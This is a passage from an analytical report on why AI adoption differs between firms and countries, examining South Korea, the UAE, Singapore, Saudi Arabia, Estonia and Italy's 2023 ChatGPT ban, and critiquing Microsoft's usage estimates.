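| Small | 7.0% | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% | 2.2 |
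| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% | 1.7 |

Small firms fell 11 percentage points further behind large ones, as ICSB emphasises, but their use of AI grew at a faster rate. Large firms were 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023 and 3.0 times as likely in 2025. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* that the OECD expects the relative gap to keep narrowing, and projects that use among large firms in 2030 could be nearly 80% higher than the average for all firms. In 2025 it was about 160% higher.

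A firm's industry matters as much as its size. According to OECD figures reported by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, AI is used by 57.3% of information and communication firms, 36.8% of professional and scientific services firms and 19.1% of manufacturers. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) used records of individual firms in 15 OECD countries and found that the gap between large and small firms does not come from the mix of sectors. It identifies education, computing skills and firms' existing digital technology as important for adoption. Firms say they are held back by a lack of expertise, the cost of introducing AI, the difficulty of connecting it to existing systems, and legal and privacy concerns, according to *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026).

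The first national results for 2026 show very fast growth in firms' use of AI in countries that were already ahead. B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports official figures for Danish firms with more than ten employees. The share using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 42% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. In Finland, the share rose by 17 points in a year to 55%, and it reached 83% among firms with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

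*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a European Commission survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms used AI or "algorithmic management". This figure is not comparable with Eurostat's 20%, because algorithmic management includes scheduling and monitoring software that may contain no AI. Most firms using these tools called their use limited and experimental.

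The share of Danish firms using AI quadrupled in three years, which is too fast for changes in the country's job mix and management to explain. Most of the growth more likely came from better and cheaper AI products, and from AI features in software that firms already had. Slow-changing national traits can help explain why Danish firms adopted AI before Romanian ones, but not how fast adoption grows afterwards in either country. Some of the present gap may be a delay that shrinks without any change in management.

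### Employers' encouragement or workers' skills

Bick and colleagues emphasise what employers do, while Henseke emphasises workers' skills, tasks and say at work. Their results conflict less than they appear to, because neither study could test the other's explanation. The working conditions survey Henseke used had no question about encouragement to use AI. Bick and colleagues measured education and occupation, but not abstract tasks within an occupation or workers' influence over decisions. Firms that consult their staff may also encourage AI use, so the effect found in each study may be due to a factor measured only in the other.

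The timing differs as well. In early 2024, few European firms had bought AI tools, and people who used ChatGPT at work had often found it themselves. By 2026, many employers were supplying assistants, so encouragement from employers may have come to matter more than workers' own skills and curiosity. Henseke's data does not include the United States, so it can't show whether American workers have more of the traits he identifies.

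Asking both sets of questions in one survey would be a cheap way to improve the evidence. If encouragement still predicted use among workers with the same tasks, skills and influence, Henseke's traits could not fully explain the link. Researchers would then need to survey the same people again a year later, to see whether workers started using AI after their employers began to encourage it or were already using it.

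A company could test the effect of encouragement more convincingly by giving all its branches the same AI tools and having managers encourage staff to use them in half the branches, chosen at random. In the survey, workers whose employers encouraged AI use but provided no tools or training were 37 percentage points more likely to use AI than workers with no support. If encouragement raised use by close to that much in the experiment, it would be a major cause of use. If only graduates with analytical work responded, encouragement and skills would both be necessary. A gain of two or three points would mean that firms mostly encourage AI use where workers already use it.

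The experiment would have to run in both the United States and Europe to explain the gap between them. A multinational could offer its accountants in Chicago and Lyon the same AI tools and the same encouragement to use them. If the Americans still used AI much more, employers' encouragement could not be the main reason for the difference.

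## South Korea: better models in the national language

Microsoft estimates that AI use in South Korea rose by more than half in a year. As with AI use among Danish firms, this growth was too fast for changes in jobs or management to explain. Nearly all South Koreans were already online and their incomes hardly changed, so the country is useful for testing explanations other than wealth and infrastructure. South Korea's figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026), and the others come from Microsoft's own reports.

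| Period | AI user share | World rank | Gain in points | World gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 25.9% | 25th | | |
| Second half of 2025 | 30.7% | 18th | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 37.1% | 16th | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 40.6% | 12th | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The rise began before the period in the table. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that AI use in South Korea had grown by more than 80% since October 2024, which implies that about 17% of working-age people used AI in October 2024. The share therefore rose by about nine points before the second half of 2025, when Microsoft says use surged.

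### Three causes and their dates

Microsoft attributes the surge in AI use to national policy, models that became much better in Korean, and a trend for AI-made images. Hwang, summarising Microsoft's next report for the news site DigitalToday, adds long-term investment in digital infrastructure and consumers' openness to new technology. South Korea already had both, so they could have strengthened the effect of other causes but can't explain why use rose sharply when it did.

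The policy decisions date from July to November 2025. In September, the government turned its AI coordinating body into a National AI Strategy Committee that brings ministries together, and it later announced plans for more AI-focused science high schools in the regions. Microsoft also counts the AI Basic Act among these decisions, but the National Assembly had passed that law in December 2024, and it took effect only in January 2026. These measures may matter in later years, but committees and planned schools don't get people using assistants within weeks, and they came too late to explain the first nine points of the rise.

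Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point for Korean speakers. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and people could use it for free, within limits, from the start. Microsoft incorrectly says that OpenAI released it to all users in April 2025. The next large improvement in Korean came with GPT-5 in August 2025.

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in late March 2025, and people around the world used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. ChatGPT's daily users in South Korea rose from 0.80 million on 1 March to a record 1.25 million on 27 March, according to Song (2025) in *ChatGPT hits 1.2m daily users in Korea amid Ghibli-style AI-generated image trend*. The number had already passed a million on 10 March, before the new feature. The calendar may explain part of that early rise, because 1 March was a Saturday and a public holiday,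 and the school year starts in March. In the week from 31 March, people installed ChatGPT 2.73 million times, four times as often as the next app, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Unwaning Ghibli Craze... ChatGPT Tops Weekly New Downloads*.

The market-research firm WiseApp estimates app use from a sample of smartphone users. The table below combines its estimates, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Leads South Korea's Smartphone App Growth With 196.6% User Surge* (2025), The Asia Business Daily's *Koreans' Favorite Generative AI Apps* (2025), The Korea Herald's *ChatGPT leads Korea AI app market* and ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개, 챗GPT 2470만 명보다 놀라운 건 사용시간 64%* (2026). The figures for January and March 2025 were calculated from reported growth.

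| Month | Monthly users of the ChatGPT app | Average monthly gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 4.1 million | |
| January 2025 | 7.3 million | 0.6 million |
| March 2025 | 10.9 million | 1.8 million |
| August 2025 | 20.3 million | 1.9 million |
| November 2025 | 21.6 million | 0.4 million |
| March 2026 | 23.3 million | 0.4 million |
| September 2026 | 24.7 million | 0.2 million |

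Nearly four fifths of the growth had happened by August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and growth then slowed sharply. This contradicts Microsoft's statement in May 2026 that ChatGPT use surged after GPT-5 came out. The image trend fits the dates better, and the jump in installations is good evidence that the trend brought in new users. But the trend was worldwide, so it explains South Korea's lead only if Koreans took it up more eagerly or were more likely to keep using ChatGPT afterwards. Microsoft says many did keep using it but gives no figures.

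Microsoft's measure rose fastest in early 2026, when the ChatGPT app was gaining few users. The two sources may measure different things. Microsoft only infers phone use from web traffic, so it would largely miss a trend that spread on phones. If both sets of figures are right, many Koreans first used ChatGPT on their phones in 2025 and then began using AI on computers in 2026. The move to computers could have a different cause, such as work or study.

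### Why a model can be worse in Korean

A language model learns from text, and far more text is available in English than in any other language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of all web content is in English, although only about 5% of people speak it as their first language. Languages such as Spanish, German and Mandarin each have roughly a tenth as much. The paper sorts languages into three groups by the amount of text available, with Japanese in the top group and Korean and Thai in the middle. When a language has less text, a model has fewer examples of its rare words and idioms to learn from, and fewer of the facts written down only in that language. Some knowledge carries over between languages, so a model that has learned chemistry mostly from English can often explain it in Korean.

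Models also divide text into pieces called tokens. A model's makers choose the tokens so that the most common strings of characters in a large collection of text are each a single token. When most of that text is English, a common English word is often one token, while a Korean word may be several. Companies charge developers by the token, and a model can process only a limited number at once. The same document can therefore cost more in Korean, take longer to process and use up more of the limit.

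With GPT-4o, OpenAI reduced the number of extra tokens that Korean text needs compared with English. In the company's announcement, the Korean version of a sample text fell from 45 tokens to 27, and the English version from 27 to 24. The Korean text had needed two thirds more tokens than the English one, and now needed an eighth more. People who use ChatGPT free or for a fixed subscription don't pay by the token, so the saving mattered mainly to firms that build products on the model.

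### How far the gap has closed

Microsoft compares three models on university entrance exams, the Korean CSAT and the American SAT.

| Model | Korean exam, score out of 100 | Korean exam, percentile | American exam, percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | Below 5th | About 70th to 80th |
| GPT-4o | 75 | About 70th | About 90th to 95th |
| GPT-5 | 100 | Above 95th | Above 95th |

The exams have different questions and different candidates, so the percentiles aren't strictly comparable. Newer models may also have been trained on old exam papers. Even so, the rise from 16 to 75 is too large to dismiss, and a student who found GPT-3.5 useless for Korean homework could reasonably have changed their mind after trying GPT-4o. Because GPT-5 reached the maximum score, this exam can't measure further improvement in Korean.

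The figures for Japanese are more comparable because they come from English and Japanese versions of the same tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, and GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 75% in English and 69% in Japanese. GPT-5 scored 85% in one language and 87% in the other, but Microsoft's text and chart seem inconsistent about which score is for which language.

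The gap in points can shrink simply because both scores approach 100%. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1.7 times as many mistakes in Japanese as in English, and GPT-4o made 1.8 times as many. GPT-4o was much better in Japanese than the earlier model, but its relative disadvantage had not shrunk. On the harder test, GPT-4o made 1.2 times as many mistakes in Japanese as in English, while GPT-5 made roughly the same number in both. Models have therefore almost closed the gap on exam questions for Japanese, and probably for Korean. But exam results are weak evidence of whether a model writes a natural email to a Korean superior, with the right level of politeness.

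### Did use grow wherever models improved?

If better models in the national language raise use, use should also have risen in other countries where models improved in the national language. Microsoft cites Japan and Thailand as examples. The table adds four economies where use started at almost the same level as in South Korea, and groups languages by how much text is available in them.

| Economy | Main language and its group | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Gain in points | Growth |
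|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Korean, middle | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 | 43% |
| Thailand | Thai, middle | 9.1% | 12.4% | 3.3 | 36% |
| Japan | Japanese, top | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 | 34% |
| Taiwan | Mandarin, top | 26.4% | 31.8% | 5.4 | 20% |
| United States | English, top | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |
| Poland | Polish, middle | 26.4% | 31.0% | 4.6 | 17% |
| Finland | Finnish, middle | 25.6% | 29.5% | 3.9 | 15% |

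Japan and Thailand grew quickly in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2026, Japan reached 24.7%, the largest relative rise of any economy that quarter according to IT之家, while สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ reported 13.4% for Thailand. But Thailand's gain in percentage points up to early 2026 was smaller than Finland's, and its growth rate was high largely because it started from a low level.

Poland and Finland are harder to reconcile with the language explanation. Their languages are in the same group as Korean, but AI use there grew no faster than in the United States. Many Finns may already have been using assistants in English, and earlier models may have handled European languages better than Korean. Microsoft also blends its figures with the global average, which could hide some growth in Europe. Still, better model performance in the national language was evidently not enough to produce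 growth like South Korea's.

The growth in Japan may also have causes other than improvements in models' Japanese. Microsoft gives several reasons for it, including national policies and a wider choice of AI products. It also reports that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub, a site for sharing software, than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. Programming languages are the same in every country, so this increase may have little to do with those improvements.

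Misra, Zamir and colleagues estimated the 20% language gap mentioned earlier, which remains after adjustment for income, internet access and other traits. The gap is 2.1 percentage points (95% range 0.4 to 3.8), compared with 11.4 points before the adjustment. To adjust, the researchers gave more weight to the countries with better-served languages that most resembled the countries with less well-served ones. Three other methods gave estimates between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but the ranges for two of them just included zero. After weighting, the comparison group provided only about as much information as 21 countries.

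The real effect could be larger. The study uses the same regional average for Benin, which it counts as French-speaking, and Burkina Faso, which it counts among countries with poorly served languages. Such pairs can't reveal an effect of language. The effect could also be smaller, because the study doesn't adjust for education or office work, which may be scarcer in countries with poorly served languages. Its conclusion that language independently drives the gap is therefore too strong. The study also found no detectable change in the gap from 2024 to 2025. It doesn't test the explanation for South Korea, because it puts Korean on the same side of the comparison as English.

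A comparison within South Korea would be more informative. If the models' improved Korean was the decisive reason that use rose, use should have risen most among people with poor English, because fluent English speakers could already use the models in English, the models' strongest language.

### Other explanations for the rise

Korean-made assistants did not cause the rise in AI use. The telecom company SK Telecom's assistant, A., had 2.45 million users in December 2024, and the start-up Wrtn's had 2.32 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI App Usage Time Increased 8 Times in One Year*. By November 2025 they had fallen to 1.8 million and 1.62 million. People moving from these apps to ChatGPT could explain only a small part of ChatGPT's growth, because the two apps together lost about 1.4 million users while ChatGPT gained roughly ten times as many. Such moves would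 have raised Microsoft's figures, because the services that Misra and colleagues count include the Korean company Naver's CLOVA X but neither A. nor Wrtn. Wrtn lost users even though it was offering GPT-5 free by September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Users Surpass 20 Million*, so access to a model with good Korean was not enough to keep them.

Distribution through a familiar app is a more likely explanation for the later growth. Since October 2025, people have been able to use ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most South Koreans use. The service had more than 13 million sign-ups by August 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao*, though some of those people may not use it regularly. Microsoft's Windows data would probably miss most conversations inside a phone app, so KakaoTalk could have raised Microsoft's figure only if people who discovered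 ChatGPT there also used it on a computer.

The evidence doesn't rule out demand from employers. *챗GPT 61%·제미나이 59% '접전'⋯46% "이젠 검색엔진 덜 쓴다"* (안 and 최, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 802 adults from an online panel, in which 37% said they used AI for work such as writing and summarising documents. A single survey can't show whether that share had grown. Figures from another app tracker, Mobile Index, are consistent with more work use. *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026) reports that the average ChatGPT user spent 163 minutes a month in the app in October 2026, up from 110 a year earlier. Claude, which people use heavily for technical work, grew from about 140,000 users to 2.1 million. Neither figure shows whether employers prompted the change.

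Microsoft's method could have exaggerated the rise, because its estimate of AI use depends on how much web traffic phones carry relative to computers. Suppose that 20% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry as much web traffic as computers, the method gives a total of 36%. If phones carry 30% more than computers, it gives about 41%. A shift in South Korea's web traffic towards phones could therefore raise its score even if nobody's use of AI changed.

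Such a shift can't explain all of the growth, because Mobile Index, which doesn't rely on Microsoft's data, puts the ChatGPT app at 18.8 million monthly users in October 2026, up 44% in a year. 정 (2026), in *韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용*, reports from the same tracker that the share of people with the Naver app who also use ChatGPT rose from 28.3% to 36.4% during 2026. Microsoft's figure of 40.6% may even be too low. It amounts to fewer than 15 million people, while WiseApp counted more than 23 million users of the ChatGPT app alone in March 2026, though WiseApp's count isn't limited to people aged 15 to 64.

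## The United Arab Emirates and Singapore: government encouragement

Microsoft attributes South Korea's rise only partly to government policy, but considers policy the main reason for AI use in the United Arab Emirates, which is the highest in its figures. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people there used AI, followed by 64.3% in Singapore and 49.9% in Ireland, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The last column of the table below divides each country's gain by the share of people who did not use AI in the first half of 2025.

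| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Gain in points | Gain as a share of earlier non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 13.9 | 34% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 5.7 | 14% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 8.7 | 15% |
| Qatar | 35.7% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 43.5% | 7.8 | 12% |
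| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 6.7 | 9% |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7% | 26.2% | | 31.4% | 7.7 | 10% |

The Emirates and Singapore initially had almost the same rate of AI use, but the gap between them has since grown to nine percentage points. Income doesn't explain why both were so far ahead in early 2025. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person, but the rate in most other rich economies was between 25% and 45%.

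### What the two governments did

The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and adopted a national strategy covering nine sectors that year. Microsoft also credits the country's AI adoption to its special visas for AI specialists, its guidelines based on broad principles, and its regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test new products under supervision. Some training is for managers, and *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) shows industrial leaders on a course at Abu Dhabi's AI university.

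Singapore published its first national AI strategy in 2019 and a second in December 2023. Its government pays for a great deal of adult training, and its civil servants have their own AI assistant, Pair. The table lists separately when each government announced a measure and when it took effect.

| Measure | Announced | In operation | Who it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates: AI lessons from kindergarten to grade 12 | May 2025 | August 2025 | Pupils in government schools |
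| Abu Dhabi: 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for digital and AI services | January 2025 | In stages to 2027 | People who use public services |
| Emirates: large data centre with OpenAI and other companies | May 2025 | In stages from 2026 | Mainly companies that need computing power |
| Singapore: S$4,000 training credit | February 2024 | May 2024 | Citizens aged 40 and over |
| Singapore: more than S$1 billion for AI | February 2024 | Over five years | Mainly researchers, specialists and firms |
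| Singapore: six months of free premium AI tools | February 2026 | 2026 at the earliest | Citizens who take selected AI courses |

When OpenAI announced the data centre, it said that the Emirates would "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The meaning of this is unclear, since people there could already use ChatGPT. Many news outlets reported that everyone in the country would get ChatGPT Plus free, but OpenAI had announced no such offer.

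Companies have also made large commitments. *UAE Takes Top Spot in Microsoft AI Diffusion Rankings*, published by UAE Preferred, a site that promotes business with the Emirates, reports that Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to infrastructure, cloud services and training. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in the country whose policies it praises, which is a reason to check its explanation against other evidence.

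### How policy could raise use

The most direct way for a government to raise AI use is to make it cheaper, but neither country had done this for its whole population when it took the lead. Singapore is spending its S$1 billion on computing power, specialists and industry rather than on subscriptions. The sum comes to about S$165 per resident, which would buy roughly six months of a $20 monthly subscription. The training credit covers approved courses but not subscriptions.

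Training could help people who have heard of AI assistants but don't know what to use them for, though in the survey of American and European workers, employers' AI training made no difference to use once their encouragement was taken into account. But those workers had jobs and often had AI tools, and a public course may reach people who have neither.

Official approval could matter more than money. A teacher or civil servant who is unsure whether the rules allow ChatGPT may avoid it or use it secretly. A minister who recommends ChatGPT removes that doubt at little cost. The government is also a large employer, so it can encourage its own staff to use it, as a company would.

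A state that uses AI in its own services also sets an example. Microsoft argues that people in the Emirates already knew AI from public services when ChatGPT arrived. Foreign residents deal with the state often because they must renew their visas. However, Microsoft's measure counts visits to 19 services, which do not include Pair or chatbots on government websites. Public services could therefore raise the figure only if people who used AI there went on to use ChatGPT or another listed service.

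Clear rules mainly help firms. A bank may put off an AI product for years if it can't tell whether the regulator will allow it, and a sandbox lets it find out. Clear rules could therefore increase business use of AI without much changing how many people use an assistant.

### Whether the policies explain the lead

AI use had reached about 59% in both countries by the first half of 2025, before the Emirates introduced AI lessons and Singapore offered free tools, so those measures can't have produced the lead. The lessons can explain little of the later growth either, because most of the pupils are under 15 and Microsoft doesn't count them.

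The early strategies came soon enough to have affected AI use, but other countries had them too. Canada published a national AI strategy in March 2017, seven months before the Emirates, and its AI use reached 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Finland began offering a free online AI course in 2018, aiming to teach 1% of its population, but its AI use in early 2026 was only 29.5%. China also adopted a national plan in 2017. Denmark has come first in every United Nations survey of digital government since 2018, yet its AI use in early 2026 was 31.2%, almost the same as in the United States.

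These cases show that an early strategy, public courses or good digital services are not enough to produce a rate like Singapore's. They don't show that policy has no effect, because some governments act on their strategies much more than others, and the government of the Emirates may have carried its strategy out more thoroughly. Microsoft's blending with the global average may also lower the figures for some European countries.

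The two leaders have much else in common. Both are small, rich and urban, nearly everyone is online, and English is widely used in business. Many international companies run their regional offices from Dubai or Singapore. More than six in ten of Singapore's employed citizens and permanent residents are professionals, managers, executives or technicians, so part of Singapore's lead probably comes from having more people in jobs where AI assistants are useful.

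Foreign professionals explain at most a small part of Singapore's rate. About 200,000 people hold the Employment Pass, its main visa for professionals and managers, which is less than 5% of the working-age population. Even if all of them used AI, they would account for fewer than five of the 64 percentage points. Most foreign workers in Singapore work in construction, shipyards, factories and private homes.

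Qatar is the best comparison for the Emirates. It is also small, urban and almost entirely online, and nearly nine in ten residents of both countries are foreigners. Qatar's GDP per person is about $80,000, well above the Emirates' $50,000, yet its rate of AI use is 30 percentage points lower. In Kuwait, another rich Gulf state with widespread internet access, the rate was 17.7% in early 2025, and Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* puts Oman's at 24.2% late that year. Wealth, internet access and a large foreign population therefore can't explain the Emirates' rate by themselves.

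Policy could explain some of the difference, but so could the jobs people do. Dubai has banks, consultancies, airlines and media companies that serve the whole region, while a larger share of Qatar's workforce came to work in construction. Qatar's government has also encouraged AI, with a national strategy since 2019. A proper comparison would look at people in the same jobs in Dubai and Doha, as Bick and colleagues did for the United States and Europe.

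The Emirates could also raise its rate of AI use without persuading anybody to start, by attracting people who already use it. Suppose that 60% of residents use AI, and that after a year newcomers make up 5% of the population and 90% of them use it. The rate would rise to 61.5% even if no existing resident had started using AI. This would be an effect of policy, since the government offers visas to AI specialists and other professionals, but a country that can't attract such people couldn't copy it.

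### What the Emirates' 73.3% measures

Microsoft's figure for AI use in the Emirates in early 2026 covers use for any purpose, although Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* describes it as use at work. Microsoft's method may also be poorly suited to the Emirates.

The method starts from Windows computers, but many people in the Emirates work in construction, driving, cleaning or private homes and have only a phone. Imagine a country of 100 people. Fifty are office workers with two computers each, one at work and one at home, and 60% of them use AI. The other fifty are labourers with only phones, and 20% of them use it. The true rate is 40%. But there is one computer per person on average, so the method could treat everybody as having one and produce an estimate that 60% use AI on a computer. It would then add phone use. If phones and computers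 carried equal web traffic, the result would be 84%.

Microsoft's estimate of phone use strongly affects the total at such high rates. If computer and phone traffic are equal, a total of 73.3% means that about 48% of people use AI on a computer, 48% on a phone and 23% on both. If every phone user also used AI on a computer, the true total would be only 48%. The same extreme assumption would reduce Singapore's figure to 40%, Qatar's to 25% and the United States' to 18%. A larger overlap could therefore mean that the Emirates' figure is much too high without changing its rank.

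The population count adds a smaller error. The Emirates' population grows quickly as foreigners arrive, so a count that is a year or two old is too low and makes computers look more common than they are. If the true population were 10% larger, 73.3% would become about 69%, again assuming equal traffic and that Microsoft's scaling of device numbers doesn't offset the error.

Other sources support Singapore's position better than the Emirates'. Singapore's Claude use per person was among the highest in the world in August 2025. Misra and colleagues also list Singapore among the countries where their results broadly agree with the World Bank's ranking by ChatGPT traffic. The Emirates is one of the Gulf states that use Claude less than expected for their incomes, although people there may prefer other assistants.

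Surveys don't settle how widely AI is used in the two countries. In an international online survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in late 2024 and early 2025, well over 90% of respondents in the Emirates used AI for work, study or private purposes. Like the Kenyan survey that found 97.5%, it probably reached few building labourers. In Singapore, the government's digital agency reported in 2025 that about three quarters of the workers it surveyed used AI at work. That is higher than Microsoft's figure for use of any kind, so there is less reason to think Microsoft's estimate is too high for Singapore.

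Singapore's high use of AI doesn't seem to come from unusually clear direction by employers. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) describes a Microsoft survey in which 24% of AI users there thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, compared with 26% worldwide. The survey covers only people who already use AI, so it can't show why other people there don't.

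### A subsidy for small firms in Singapore

Singapore pays small and medium-sized firms up to half the cost of approved software, including some AI products. Large firms can't get this grant, so they are a rough comparison group. According to Singapore's digital agency, the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, while the share of large firms using it rose from 44% to 62.5%.

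Comparing Singapore's smaller and larger firms doesn't show whether the subsidy worked, because the two groups were too different at the outset. Use among the smaller firms grew to about three and a half times its earlier level, compared with 1.4 times among the larger ones, but the larger firms gained more in percentage points (18.5 against 10.3). Use also grew faster in relative terms among small firms in the European Union, from a similarly low start. Comparing firms just below and just above the size limit for the subsidy would be much more convincing.

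### Saudi Arabia's rise in rank

Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th to 25th in the second quarter of 2026, the largest rise in rank of any country, according to สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์. Its rate rose less strikingly, by 5.2 points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Qatar gained the same amount but stayed in tenth place, and the United States gained half a point less. A small gain could move a country up several places because only 1.6 points separated 20th place from 25th in early 2026.

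The Saudi communications regulator found a much faster rise. Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026) reports that 45.2% of internet users used AI tools in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The rate was 55.7% among people in their twenties and 14.8% among those aged 60 to 74. Nearly all Saudis are online, so the rate for the whole population should be similar, but Microsoft's figure for late 2025 is only 26.2%.

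The Saudi regulator's survey includes people as young as ten, and 53.4% of those aged 10 to 19 used AI. It may also count occasional use that Microsoft misses. If the regulator's figure is more accurate, Saudi Arabia was about level with Microsoft's estimates for Ireland and France. Comparing the Saudi survey with Microsoft's estimate for the Emirates would still be a mistake, because a similar survey there might also give a higher figure.

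Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Use of AI Tools Surges to 45.2%* (2026) links the rise to the government's "Year of Artificial Intelligence 2026". The survey describes use in 2025, so a campaign in 2026 can't have caused the rise. Earlier programmes fit the dates better. In 2024 the government began a programme to teach a million citizens about AI, and in 2025 it added the subject to the school curriculum. But in 2025 AI-made images also spread around the world, and use grew quickly in countries with no such programme.

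### Estonia's schools

Estonia has come closer to a real test by giving AI tools to most of an age group through AI Leap, a partnership between the state and technology entrepreneurs. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* set out a plan to start on 1 September 2025 with 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers. Vocational schools and new tenth-graders would join a year later. Euronews (2026) gives a total of 48,000 pupils and 6,700 teachers over two years. In November 2026 Eurydice, the EU's information network on education, reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools.

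Pupils get an app that OpenAI developed with Estonian and American researchers. Ordinary ChatGPT tries to give a complete answer, but this version asks questions that lead pupils towards one. For example, a pupil who asks about the chemical properties of metals first has to say what they already know, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

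Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the programme had offered premium accounts to 99% of upper secondary schools. In December 2025, 59% of teachers had activated their accounts and 1,456 used them each week. By March 2026, 71% had activated them and 3,523 used them each week. If the number of eligible teachers stayed the same, the number of activated accounts grew by only a fifth, so the share of them used each week must have doubled. Giving teachers accounts evidently did not lead to regular use straight away.

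These figures show that teachers used the accounts, but not that the programme led more teachers to use AI. Some may have switched from a private ChatGPT account, and others would have started anyway. Participation is voluntary, and there is no comparison group of teachers without accounts. The Christmas holidays may also have lowered the December count.

AI use among pupils had even less room to grow. According to AI Leap's own description, reproduced in Expertisenetwerk Bèta Onderwijs' *AI Leap Estland* (2025), 64% to 90% of Estonian students already used AI, mostly free versions that helped them finish schoolwork faster. The programme's head told Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, that competing with the tools pupils use at home would be pointless. The programme aims to change how pupils use AI rather than how many use it.

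Estonia has roughly 860,000 people of working age, so even if all 48,000 pupils became users, the national rate would rise by only 0.6 to 2 percentage points, assuming 64% to 90% of them were users already. Microsoft's figures wouldn't show this rise clearly, because Misra and colleagues give separate estimates only for countries with at least two million people, and Estonia has 1.36 million.

The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to study how the app affects learning, motivation and study habits. The researchers can see what pupils write in the app, but not what they ask ChatGPT at home. The trial may show whether Estonia's approach is good for pupils without showing whether it increases AI use.

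Estonia's timetable also offers a way to study use, because pupils in general schools could join a year before vocational pupils of the same age. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025), a Tallinn University study, surveyed 15,631 pupils in grades 6 to 12 in 2024, before the programme began. A repeat survey in both kinds of school in spring 2026 could have compared the change in total AI use between pupils with and without the app. The comparison would work only if use had been rising at a similar rate in both groups beforehand.

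Singapore's training credit allows a better test because it depends on age. Citizens aged 41 have received S$4,000 and those aged 38 have not, but the two groups are similar in most other ways. A clear jump in AI use at age 40 would be good evidence that the credit raised it. If use instead fell smoothly with age, as it does in most countries, the credit would have had little effect, and Singapore's high rate would have another cause.

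## Italy and the European Union: a temporary ban and common rules

If government encouragement can raise AI use, restrictions should be able to lower it, and their effect is easier to see when they begin suddenly. In spring 2023, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks while people in neighbouring countries kept it. This is early evidence, from when ChatGPT was four months old and much weaker than today's assistants, but it comes closer to an experiment than comparisons between countries with different policies.

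### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, as the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The order told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italian internet addresses.

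The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, repeats the Garante's further objections that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI intended it only for users over 13.

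The authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also added an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. These changes barely inconvenienced adults, so they probably had little lasting effect on use.

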